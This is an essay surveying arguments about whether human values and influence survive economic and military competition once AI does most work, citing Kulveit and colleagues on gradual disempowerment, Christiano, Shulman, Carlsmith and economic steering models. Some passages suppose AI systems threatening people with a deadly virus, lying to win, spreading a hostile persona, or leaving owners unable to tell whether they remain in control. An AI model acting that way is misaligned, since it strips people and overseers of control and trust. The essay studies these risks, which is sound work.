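The economy depends on people as workers and consumers, and their wages fund much of what they buy. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of the country's income for more than a century. Someone can buy a coffee because she earns a wage, and the farmer and the barista supply it because they want wages too. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, people moved to other work, but AI may be able to do that work as well.

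Firms would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. They also have to pay minimum wages and payroll taxes when they employ people. The replacement may even begin before AI can do the work, because students won't spend years learning a skill they expect AI to have soon, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive. Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

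Some proponents of this view distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly if AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions. For absolute disempowerment, either the AI systems would also need money and purposes of their own, or their owners would have to let other people go without necessities.

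Culture depends on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. This safeguard is weak, and some ideologies have still killed many people. But if AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread even if it ruined everyone who believed it. AI could also test many versions of a message to find the most persuasive one, and people would have less time to learn to resist it.

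The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent this behavior, so the case shows that AI can spread such patterns but also that people can still correct them.

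Human culture might also flourish but lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little power over the states around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before.

### A state that doesn't need its citizens

The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that governments became more responsive partly because they needed people's taxes, labour and military service. The oil states that Drago pointed to, which scholars call rentier states, are a partial exception. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public much.

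A hypothetical democracy raises £100 billion a year in tax, £80 billion of it from workers and what they buy. It spends £10 billion on schools. Better-educated workers earn more, which brings in an extra £12 billion in tax, so the state has a financial reason to keep the schools open even if its finance minister doesn't care about children. If workers strike for a month, the state loses nearly £7 billion. If the president cancels an election and orders soldiers to clear protesters from the streets, the soldiers may refuse if they find their own relatives there.

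Some decades later, AI does most of the work. The state now raises £200 billion, mainly from companies that run data centres, and workers contribute only £5 billion. If the return on schooling has fallen in proportion, the same £10 billion spent on schools brings in £0.75 billion. The schools used to earn the treasury a net £2 billion and now lose it £9.25 billion. A month's strike costs the state about £0.4 billion. Drones patrol the streets, and the few officers who command them were picked for their loyalty.

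People can still vote, but the state can now ignore them. The ministers may be decent people who keep the schools open because they believe in education, but a rival that closes its schools has £9.25 billion more to spend on data centres and weapons. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes (2024), who argues more generally that an apparently beneficial invention can make people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

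One reply is that the schools now cost less than 5% of a much larger budget, so a rich country could afford them for a long time unless its rivals were ready to exploit a small advantage. Citizens' loss of bargaining power is harder to make up for, because a government that stays generous does so by choice, and they have fewer ways to respond if a later government chooses differently.

### How the losses reinforce each other

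Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another in ways that help or harm people, so the others won't necessarily compensate when one stops serving the public. The state can pay an income to people who lose their wages, and the press can expose a state that misbehaves. But tobacco companies used their money for decades to sway both governments and popular attitudes.

In the imagined democracy, the companies that run the data centres pay most of the taxes. Ministers therefore have far more reason to give in when these companies threaten to move abroad than when workers threaten to strike. The companies can spend some of their profits campaigning for lighter regulation, which would raise their profits further. They may also own the AI assistants that voters rely on to understand the debate.

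Attempts to fix one institution can also put more strain on another. Suppose the state taxes the companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens can buy food again, but they now depend for it on a state that used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose taxing AI revenues, but they argue that redistribution works only as long as the state remains accountable, and that the same changes make accountability less likely.

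### Why obedient AI is not enough

Much technical research on AI safety aims to make a system do what its developer or user intends. Every system in the imagined democracy already does this. The company's AI lobbies as the company asked, the police drones follow lawful orders, and the treasury's AI correctly reports that schools lose money. Making these systems more obedient would not solve the problem, which comes from what their owners have reason to ask for.

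An owner who sees the danger may still have little choice, because having a person check the work puts her firm at a disadvantage, as it did with the cleaning robots. Supervision also gets harder as AI systems do more work, faster, on matters that fewer people understand. Hendrycks adds that people who rely on a helpful machine may lose the ability to do without it, much as many drivers can no longer find their way without GPS.

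Good advice is of limited use to people who no longer have the power to act on it, which is a problem for the optimistic reply that obedient AI would also make excellent advisers. On that view, citizens could ask their assistants whether a policy would weaken them in twenty years, and AI negotiators could help them reach agreements that are too complicated today. Kulveit and colleagues share some of this hope and propose AI delegates to represent people's interests at machine speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AI surpasses people are feasible only if they are made beforehand. As long as nobody knows who will win, everyone has a reason to insure against losing.

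### Can owners and voters keep control?

People can have power without working. Shareholders already control companies whose work they could not do themselves, and AI might just make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Millidge's (2025) argument that English landowners had most of the wealth when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. When an economy grows fast, owning the old assets doesn't guarantee a share in the new ones.

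The example is less bleak than it looks, because the landowners lost their position over generations, many of them stayed rich, and they could have bought railway shares. Investors who own shares across the whole market today would automatically own some of whatever replaces it. But most people own few shares or none, and ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. If shareholders hand every decision to AI systems to keep up with other shareholders, they may also lose most of their control over what they own.

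Voters have a better claim to keep control, because the vote doesn't depend on wealth. Retired people neither work nor serve in the army, yet democracies pay them large pensions. A pessimist would reply that this doesn't test a state that needs nobody, because pensioners have working children and workers support pensions in the expectation of growing old themselves. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s, and it remains one. But its government still needs workers, and no oil state has been able to replace its police and civil servants with machines. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when a state becomes less dependent on its people, but nobody knows whether they can survive when the state hardly needs people at all.

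To find out early whether this is happening, Kulveit and colleagues propose that statisticians report AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count how many major corporate decisions AI systems make with little human involvement. If people's incomes fell but their influence over law and spending did not, that would count against the theory.

### Binding the competitors

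If rivalry between states and firms drives the process, one radical answer is to end the rivalry. Alexander doubts that an ordinary authoritarian state could do this, because foreign competitors without its restrictions would overtake it. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", a power strong enough to protect human values from competition everywhere, which would be a good singleton in Bostrom's sense.

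Such a power could easily be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. A bad singleton would not have to worry about invasion, emigration or unfavourable comparisons with its neighbours, as bad governments do today. It might also fix one group's values for everyone. Bostrom replies that a singleton need not be a dictatorship. It could be a democratic world government that prevents only a few kinds of destructive competition and allows great variety beneath it. This answers the charge that a singleton must be tyrannical, but leaves open how to ensure a good one.

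Gradual disempowerment suggests that a singleton would remove the pressure to treat people badly without restoring the old reason to treat them well. No rival could profit from its generosity, but if AI did the work and the policing, a world government would need its citizens no more than the imagined democracy did, and they would have nowhere else to go. Ending competition would therefore protect people only if they had some other power over whoever was in charge.

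Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own and building faster forms of democracy, rather than creating a singleton. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, since the more wealth a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. If only one country adopted strict limits, it might preserve its citizens' influence but grow poorer, leaving the most powerful economies in places where people have the least say. They therefore think success depends on international coordination, and admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

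## The view that good values can hold their own in competition

People need a plan to bind the competitors only if good values would lose without one. Some researchers think good values could do quite well in open competition, because people who hold them can use the same methods as rivals who care only about winning.

### Copying whatever works

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined that people control 99% of the world's resources and AI systems with other aims control 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI systems. If the AI systems gained influence by building factories or buying land, every group could do the same. All hundred competitors would then have equal prospects, so people should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher,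 and examined the assumption behind it.

Strategy-stealing is the idea that holders of one set of values can keep their share of influence by copying whatever strategy gains influence for holders of another. Christiano specified that the influence has to be flexible, meaning its owners can decide later how to use it. People don't yet know what they will want in the far future, so a strategy that forced them to choose now would be much less useful.

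The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. So if the second player had a method that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then copy the method. The players can't both win, so no such method exists. The proof doesn't show which moves the first player should make, though, and competitors in the real world have to find the right moves and be able to make them.

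Christiano listed many ways in which people might fail to do so. Most obviously, they may not learn how to build AI that works for them. Their rivals would then have better planners, and people could not copy the plans. People are also fragile, so an AI system could threaten to release a deadly virus and people could not make the same threat in return. In the discussion that followed, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

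Many people also care more about next year than about the next thousand years. Christiano thought this might give the AI systems a one-time advantage. Suppose people invest half of their 99% for the long term and spend the rest on themselves. They then have 49.5 units of long-term investment to the AI systems' 1, or 98% of the total, which is only slightly less than before. But the advantage is one-time only if people keep the long-term half separate and reinvest everything it earns. If they instead spend half of each year's income, their wealth grows half as fast as the AI systems', and their share of the total shrinks every year.

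A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI system that defers to its owner will also defer to her mistakes. Christiano replied that she needn't give it narrow orders, such as to start a car company, and could instead tell it to make money and keep her in control of the money. But he accepted that she might be unable to tell whether she was in control, so she would have to trust the system's understanding of what control means to her.

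### Growing first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space, where competition could last longest. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at almost full speed to the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start using what they hold for good lives. This would remove most of the Locusts' apparent advantage, which is that they never stop to make anyone happy.

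Both civilisations would expand by sending out probes that build copies of themselves. A Eudaimonian probe would have to carry an extra instruction to start producing welfare later. Any probe would already need an AI system, star maps and a library of technology, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to its stored data. The engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the data, so the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a smaller setback than a meteorite strike would cause.

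Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years. More distant ones are receding too fast to catch. The race therefore ends before a small enough speed disadvantage can matter. If it went on forever, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would be decisive, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones.

The instruction also has to survive billions of years of copying. Shulman thought it could, because computers can compare spare copies and correct errors far better than living cells can. An early reader accepted the argument but noted how much foresight and self-control it requires, though patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

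On Earth, the owner of Firm A could try the same approach. She could allow long shifts for ten years, buy out her rival with the profits and then bring back the limit. But that would do nothing for the drivers who crashed in the meantime, and by then her managers might see no reason for a limit. Patience can therefore protect values about how people use their wealth, such as building parks or funding the arts, but not values about how they get it.

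### What a small handicap does over time

Suppose two factions start with equal resources. One grows continuously at 3% a year, and the other grows at 2% because it honours a value. After *t* years the slower faction holds 1/(1 + e^(0.01*t*)) of the total. Suppose instead that the faction honouring the value loses 10% of its resources once, at the start, because it does so, and both then grow at the same rate. That faction holds 0.9/1.9 of the total, however long they compete.

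| Years | Share if growth is 1 point lower | Share after a single 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 47% |
| 100 | 27% | 47% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 47% |

For about ten years, slower growth does less damage than the single loss. After five centuries, it leaves the faction with almost nothing in relative terms, even though the annual difference is small enough for an economist to miss. Whether a loss recurs therefore matters more than how large it looks today.

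At 2% a year, the slower faction's resources still grow more than sevenfold in a century. People who only want to live by their own values may not mind a falling share, provided their rivals leave them alone. But the falling share will matter to them if a much richer rival can take what they have. It will also matter to people who care about what happens everywhere, such as someone who wants to end all torture.

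If AI speeds up growth, years may be a poor measure of how long a faction can keep its share. When honouring a value reduces a faction's growth rate by a fixed fraction, its final share depends on how much its rival grows, not on how long that takes. Suppose two factions start equal and the rival grows a millionfold, which takes about 460 years at 3% a year but only 46 years at 30%. A faction that gives up 1% of its growth rate ends with 47% of the total. A faction that gives up half its growth rate grows only a thousandfold and ends with 0.1%.

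### The rival that only wants to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed Shulman's Locusts in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025. He uses "goodness" to mean things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He thinks people confuse several problems that have different solutions.

Carlsmith thinks that in the long run advanced AI will outcompete human workers in almost every job. But a parent who hires a guard to protect her children doesn't have to be good at fighting, because the guard does that for her. AI systems might likewise do the work while being directed by human values. Carlsmith finds this picture odd in several ways, but it explains how human values could remain competitive when human labour is not.

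Developers may also find it harder to train an AI system to pursue good values than simple ones, since counting clicks is easier than measuring whether people are better off. The term "alignment tax" usually refers to this extra difficulty, which research may reduce. Carlsmith argues that even after that, good values could still be a handicap because of what they require. For example, an AI system that has learned perfectly never to lie may lose to one that lies.

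Carlsmith also sets aside races that all the competitors regret, such as arms races or the contest between the two haulage owners. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people agree to stop them. He thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't adequately distinguish these races from cases in which one competitor doesn't want to stop.

The Locusts are his example of a competitor that doesn't want to stop. A machine that wanted only paperclips would be a ruthless rival, but it would want matter to make them, so it would have a reason to agree with its rivals that nobody should waste galaxies. A locust-like system wants growth for its own sake. It would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and no agreement could offer it anything better. A good actor that copied this strategy would destroy the resources it was competing for.

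Shulman had partly anticipated this. He expected the Eudaimonians to burn some resources too, early on, when a little extra speed would gain them many more galaxies than they used up. Burning would gain them less as the universe filled up, and only the Locusts would burn the last galaxies. The Locusts' advantage depends on how much speed burning a galaxy adds, and it is very small if probes can get close to the speed of light without such waste. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics.

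Some of the other handicaps Carlsmith describes are much more familiar. Good people may refuse to lie or steal. They would also refuse to cause suffering or tyranny, which the most competitive way of running an economy may involve. They have frail human bodies to protect, and they may spend resources making sure that their successors share their values. They may also stop to think about whether a plan is wrong while a less reflective rival goes ahead. Carlsmith is wary of the comforting reply that free societies have outcompeted dictatorships, because it relies on about a century of evidence and a small sample of the political systems people could try.

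Carlsmith admits that his argument has an unfair advantage, since he can choose the rival. It would be very surprising if good values could match every possible set of values, but real markets and armies may never produce a Locust, and some bad values come with handicaps. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked in a single order, because a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. He still thinks there is some pressure towards the Locusts, because an agent that comes to value growth a little more for its own sake will usually grow a little more.

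### Can competition produce good values?

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), the AI researcher argues that competition created many good values. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight one another. Millidge thinks evolution gave people affection and friendship for this reason, and anger so that they would punish cheats. He points out that plankton compete about as harshly as anything does, yet this has produced a great variety of species rather than one winner. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

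He thinks AI systems might develop cooperative values in a similar way if many of them have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. These conditions might not hold, since one system could become much stronger than all the others combined. People also need simple rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out every case, whereas AI systems might be able to calculate exactly when cheating pays.

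Millidge gives good reasons to doubt that competition always destroys values, but his argument applies only to values that help a group win. As Hendrycks warned, a cooperative society of AI systems might gain nothing from including people.

### Competition or control

If some values can't win an open contest, people could limit the contest. They could forbid anyone to create locust-like systems, or cap military spending, population growth or the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he also finds it frightening, because someone would have to predict which values will become too competitive and suppress their holders before they grow strong. He compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

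Like Bostrom's singleton, such control could prove tyrannical. It could also become an incompetent monopoly that prevents anyone from learning or experimenting. Even good control could leave a civilisation weak if it later met outsiders who had never accepted the limits.

How much of this risk to accept depends on how bad unlimited competition would be. Carlsmith thinks a world of Locusts might be less empty than it sounds. They would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If every intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness, but nobody knows whether all such agents are conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and notes that cooperative agents often aren't kind to the weak. He concludes that such a world could plausibly be bad enough that people shouldn't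 just let competition run.

### Is a small share safe?

A faction that has fallen behind can still live by its values if nobody can take what it has. Shulman's patient civilisation also needs protection from seizure, because it will be spending on happy lives while its neighbours may be spending on weapons.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, presenting Millidge's analysis of war between galaxies, argues that defenders would have a large advantage. An attacker in the Andromeda galaxy would see targets in the Milky Way where they were 2.5 million years ago, and a laser beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Anything that had moved unpredictably would be safe. A missile could steer, but at 90% of the speed of light, the defender would have up to 250,000 years of warning and would only have to nudge it off course. An invasion fleet would have to carry fuel for braking, and its exhaust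 would be visible for thousands of years. Millidge cautions in his original essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, by contrast, argues in *Colder Wars* that deterrence would fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Timing may explain some of this disagreement, because Wiblin assumes the defender has already scattered its people across a galaxy. He agrees that a civilisation on one planet is an easy target.

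An attacker might also destroy everything without conquering it first. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at the speed of light. Stone thinks that if hundreds of thousands of independent settlements could each trigger such a disaster, one almost inevitably would. One reader replies that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would put some settlements permanently out of reach. Another reply puts the danger much lower, on the grounds that a civilisation able to harness a whole star is almost invulnerable unless physicists are badly mistaken.

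A reader who responded to Carlsmith's talk guessed there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and so estimated that ignoring the Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. This is a personal guess, and 20% would still be an enormous loss, but much of Carlsmith's worry depends on who would win a war with the Locusts.

The arguments about distant galaxies don't carry over to rivals on Earth, where a missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour and a richer state can use trade and bribery as well as weapons. Even in space, strong defences would make it more important to settle early. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it. That would protect a slow civilisation once it was established, but it would also encourage everyone to launch early, which would disadvantage people who want to think first.

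### Three values and what they cost

Of three values that often come up in this debate, leaving some resources unused, as people do when they protect a wilderness, probably puts a faction at the smallest disadvantage. If a faction sets aside a tenth of its land once and puts the rest to work, it keeps 47% of the resources in use, as in the table. If it sets aside a tenth of every new gain, it gives up a tenth of its growth rate and has only about 20% by the time its rival has grown a millionfold. It may also have to guard the reserve, because unused land is tempting to a rival. The faction could tell whether its disadvantage will grow by checking whether the reserve expands along with its economy and whether guarding it takes more and more resources. Putting off protection until later doesn't help much, since nobody can restore an ancient forest after clearing it.

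The cost of avoiding suffering in productive processes is harder to estimate. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, warns that advanced AI may run huge numbers of small programs that work enough like pain in human brains to count as suffering. It adds that "profit and power may take precedence over pity". If engineers can design an equally efficient program that doesn't suffer, they pay only once, for the research and the replacement. But if something like pain is the most efficient way to teach a system to avoid damage, every painless system will learn more slowly or need more computing power, and the cost will recur.

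Engineers could test whether preventing suffering in an AI system adds a one-off or a recurring cost by building versions with and without suffering and comparing their running costs after the redesign, over several generations of the technology. A gap that persisted rather than closed would suggest a recurring cost. But nobody has a reliable way to tell which version of an AI system suffers. The comparison is easier with farm animals. A farmer who gives hens more room pays for a bigger barn once, but if the hens eat more because they move around more, she pays for the extra feed every year.

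Keeping people in decisions looks like the largest competitive disadvantage of the three if they have to approve everything. As with inspecting rooms cleaned by robots, approval takes a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Once an AI-run company can complete a round of planning and investment in an hour, an hour of human approval doubles the time. If growth depends on the number of rounds, the company then grows half as fast, which was enough to reduce a faction to 0.1% of the total.

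People could instead make fewer decisions. If the AI systems stopped for a week each year while people chose the goals, the company would give up about 2% of its growth rate and would still have a 43% share when its rival had grown a millionfold. If the systems kept working during that week, the loss might be close to zero. The loss might also occur only once, if people can set up AI delegates that apply their instructions at machine speed and still report to them faithfully. Researchers could test this by comparing similar firms with and without human approval as their AI gets faster. If the firms with approval fell behind during setup and then grew at the same rate as the others, the loss would be one-off. If they kept falling further behind, it would be recurring. Human approval could make up for the delay if it caught serious enough mistakes.

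## The view that policy can redirect innovation

How much a firm loses by keeping people in its decisions depends partly on the tools it can buy. Engineers might build very different AI systems if customers paid them to make human approval quick and useful rather than to remove it. Several economists and computer scientists think governments can change what engineers find worth building. They see this as a more practical way to protect a value than ending competition or asking firms to ignore their competitors.

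The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made the historical case in *Power and Progress* (2023). In their account, an invention helps workers if it gives them new, more valuable work and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. For decades, English textile factories gave workers little of either. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore reject the common belief that better machines eventually raise everyone's wages. They think the most influential people choose which inventions to pursue, so they want workers and voters to have more influence. They also favour subsidies for technology that makes workers more useful.

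The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the pace of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because companies have to build products around new methods, and hospitals and banks have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They expect people to stay in control throughout, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. If they are right, lawmakers have time to see what goes wrong and respond.

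Claude took over coding at Anthropic quickly, which is some evidence against this forecast. But a software company adopting its own product faces few of the obstacles that a hospital does, so its experience is weak evidence about the rest of the economy. It may be better evidence about AI research, where other writers worry most about speed.

### How profit directs research

This view draws on the economic theory of directed technical change, which explains how prices, market size, subsidies and past research determine which kinds of technology people invent. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues applied the theory to clean and dirty energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012).

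In their model, scientists choose in each period whether to improve clean machines or dirty ones. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent for one period and profits from the better machine. She therefore compares the profit she can expect from clean research, Π_c, with the profit from dirty research, Π_d:

Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

Here η is the chance that a project succeeds, *p* is the price of each kind of energy, *L* is the number of workers who produce it, and *A* is the quality of the existing machines. The exponent depends on α, the share of machines in production.

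The price effect draws scientists towards the less advanced technology, because its energy is scarcer and sells for more, which makes the machines that produce it more valuable. The market-size effect draws them towards the sector with more workers, who need more machines. Past research draws them towards the more advanced technology, because they build on existing machines and a 5% improvement to a good machine adds more than a 5% improvement to a poor one.

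Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones, projects are equally likely to succeed, and α is one third. Users also switch easily, so when dirty energy becomes 1% more expensive relative to clean energy, they use about 4% more clean energy relative to dirty (an elasticity of substitution of 4). Clean energy is scarcer, and the price effect doubles the reward for clean research. But the clean sector employs only a quarter as many workers, and its machines are half as good. Clean research therefore pays only a quarter as much as dirty research (2 × 1/4 × 1/2). Every scientist chooses dirty research, which widens the gap in machine quality and makes the same choice more attractive next year.

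### When a temporary subsidy is enough

To get the scientists in this example to switch to clean research, a government has to subsidise it enough to raise its profit roughly fourfold. If clean machines then improve by 5% a year while dirty ones stay the same, the clean machines catch up in about 15 years. After that the government can end the subsidy, because the market-size effect and past research favour clean energy.

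Delay makes this much more expensive. If the government waits ten years while dirty machines improve by 5% a year, the dirty machines end up more than three times as good as the clean ones. The subsidy then has to raise profits more than tenfold and last about 25 years. While the subsidy lasts, the economy also grows more slowly because its scientists are working on the worse machines.

A temporary subsidy works only if clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy. Acemoglu and colleagues put the threshold at an elasticity of 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example. Between 1 and this threshold, a subsidy can still move all the scientists to clean research, but dirty production keeps growing. At an elasticity of 1.2, it grows by about 1% a year even though nobody is improving dirty machines, because clean progress makes the whole economy richer, which raises demand for dirty energy.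 The government then has to regulate permanently. If the elasticity is below 1, clean and dirty energy are complements, and only an end to growth prevents an environmental disaster.

Acemoglu and colleagues think the optimistic case is the realistic one for energy, provided people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. They also assume that the environment is initially healthy enough to survive the transition. They recommend a carbon tax to reduce current pollution and a research subsidy to influence future technology. A government that used only the tax for both purposes would have to set it wastefully high.

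The most encouraging result on competition between countries comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Acemoglu and colleagues added a second country to the model. They found that regulation in the rich North alone might avoid a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Global coordination would still be better, but if clean machines become the better buy, even countries that don't care about pollution have a reason to use them.

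### Evidence from air conditioners and cars

This view assumes that inventors respond to prices, and there is good evidence that they do. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999). When energy prices were stable, inventors made air conditioners cheaper to buy, but after oil prices rose sharply, they made air conditioners more energy-efficient. But an oil shock affects the whole economy at once, so something else could have changed the inventors' priorities.

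Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, followed individual firms in the car industry. They collected patents from 80 countries over several decades and separated those for clean technologies, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, from those for the internal combustion engine. Governments tax fuel at different rates, and carmakers sell in different countries, so a tax rise in one country affects some firms much more than others. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology.

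The study also supports the theory's claim about past research. Firms tended to keep patenting the kind of technology, clean or dirty, that they had patented before, and other inventors' work had a similar influence. Aghion and colleagues used their estimates to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technologies to overtake dirty ones.

This is strong evidence that governments can redirect research in at least one large industry, but weaker evidence that they can protect a value when doing so makes the product worse, since an electric car still gets its driver to work. The fuel tax also gave carmakers a selfish reason to develop cleaner cars, because those that didn't would have lost customers to those that did. Where governments can arrange incentives like this, competition helps to protect the value.

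### AI that assists people and AI that replaces them

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have applied similar ideas to work. According to the summary of their research in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), automation displaces people from existing tasks, while inventions that create new tasks for people restore demand for their labour. If inventors focus too much on replacing people, both wages and productivity growth can suffer.

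That paper also proposes an inexpensive way to steer AI research. Developers compete for high scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. A benchmark that scores a system working alone rewards developers for building systems that don't need people, so the paper recommends scoring how much people gain from working with the system. A university could publish such a test without anyone's permission. It would probably influence researchers more than sales departments, though, because customers who want to cut staff will still ask how well the system works alone.

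A temporary subsidy could put clean energy ahead for good, but only if clean research builds mainly on earlier clean research, with limited help from advances in the dirty sector. A subsidy for AI that assists workers may not have the same lasting effect, because such AI has much more in common with AI that replaces workers than a solar panel has with an oil rig. Both may run on the same language model. A subsidy for software that helps a solicitor draft letters might therefore pay for much of the research needed to draft them without a solicitor.

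Improving an AI assistant can also shrink the role of the person it assists, whereas solar panels stay clean however cheap they become. If an assistant reduces a solicitor's part of a case from ten hours to ten minutes, her firm may need far fewer solicitors even though the software still only assists. A subsidy meant to protect jobs would have to reward software that creates new and useful work for solicitors, which is harder to measure than a car's emissions.

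### What a government gains by automating less

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, asked what a government should do if it can influence technology but can't easily move money from the people who gain to the people who lose. If it could move that money perfectly, it should let firms choose the most productive technology and then share out the proceeds. Otherwise, it may do better to accept a slightly less productive technology under which poorer people earn more.

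In one of their examples, firms use machines for some tasks and workers for the rest. The owners of the machines earn a share of income equal to the share of tasks that firms automate. If capital and labour are equally plentiful, firms automate half the tasks, which maximises output. Their formula gives the following results if a government makes firms automate less, with maximum output set at 100:

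| Tasks automated | Total output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 40% | 98 | 59 | 39 |
| 30% | 92 | 64 | 28 |
| 20% | 82 | 66 | 16 |

Reducing automation from 50% to 40% of tasks lowers output by only 2% and raises workers' income by about 18%. Reducing it from 30% to 20% lowers output by another tenth of its maximum and adds very little to workers' income.

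Competition could change this result considerably. Owners lose about a fifth of their income in the first step, which gives them a strong reason to move their machines to a country without the rule, but they can't because the model contains only one economy. The model also has no rival state that could spend the extra output on weapons. Losing 2% of output once would hardly weaken a country, but if lower profits also reduced investment every year, the country would keep falling further behind.

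A government also has to know which inventions help workers, and the label "assistant" is a poor guide. Korinek and Stiglitz count ride-sharing apps as technology that makes labour more productive, because drivers spend less time looking for passengers. But drivers earn less if demand doesn't grow as fast as the supply of rides, which Korinek and Stiglitz suspect is what happened. Automation, on the other hand, can raise earnings. Software that diagnoses patients might do so for doctors by increasing the demand for their advice.

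People who are optimistic about jobs often hope for a large increase in demand. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) traces this hope to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently. Demand grows this much only if buyers respond strongly to lower prices. Cheaper legal advice might bring in many clients who now go without it, but few people would attend more funerals if funerals were cheaper. A subsidy for AI that assists workers could therefore help solicitors but do little for undertakers.

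### Does replacement keep its cost advantage?

Mechanize's founders would say that such policies only delay the outcome, because AI that does the whole job will eventually be cheaper than a person with an AI assistant. Korinek and Stiglitz have a good partial answer, which is that policy creates some of that cost advantage. They note that labour is the most heavily taxed factor of production, which encourages firms to replace it.

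Suppose a clerk costs her employer £40,000 a year, including £10,000 in tax, and software that does the same work costs £35,000. The employer saves £5,000 by buying the software, but the country spends £35,000 on work the clerk would have done for £30,000. If the government taxed the two equally, the clerk would keep her job and the country would be slightly richer.

Firms may also automate to gain power over their staff. Workers with rare skills can demand high pay, so a firm may prefer a less productive method that makes them easier to replace. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, profit-maximising firms do this even though it reduces output. A government that stopped them could raise both pay and output, and in such cases protecting workers would make the economy more competitive.

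These answers become weaker as AI gets cheaper. If the software costs only £3,000, the country gives up £27,000 a year by keeping the clerk at the same task, and no adjustment to payroll taxes will save her job. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) accept much of this in their revised paper. They find that as technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but beyond a threshold its benefits decline and governments do better to redistribute income. Steering is also more valuable where safety nets are less efficient. As labour loses its economic value, they would direct innovation less towards productivity and more towards human well-being.

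This narrows their disagreement with Mechanize to how long steering remains worthwhile and what people should do with that time. It also creates a problem for anyone who wants citizens to keep their influence, because past the threshold people would depend on redistribution just as the state came to need them less. This is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz themselves doubted that politicians could sustain transfers large enough to support everyone AI displaced. They added that, besides income, jobs give people identity and meaning, which firms tend to neglect because markets don't price them properly.

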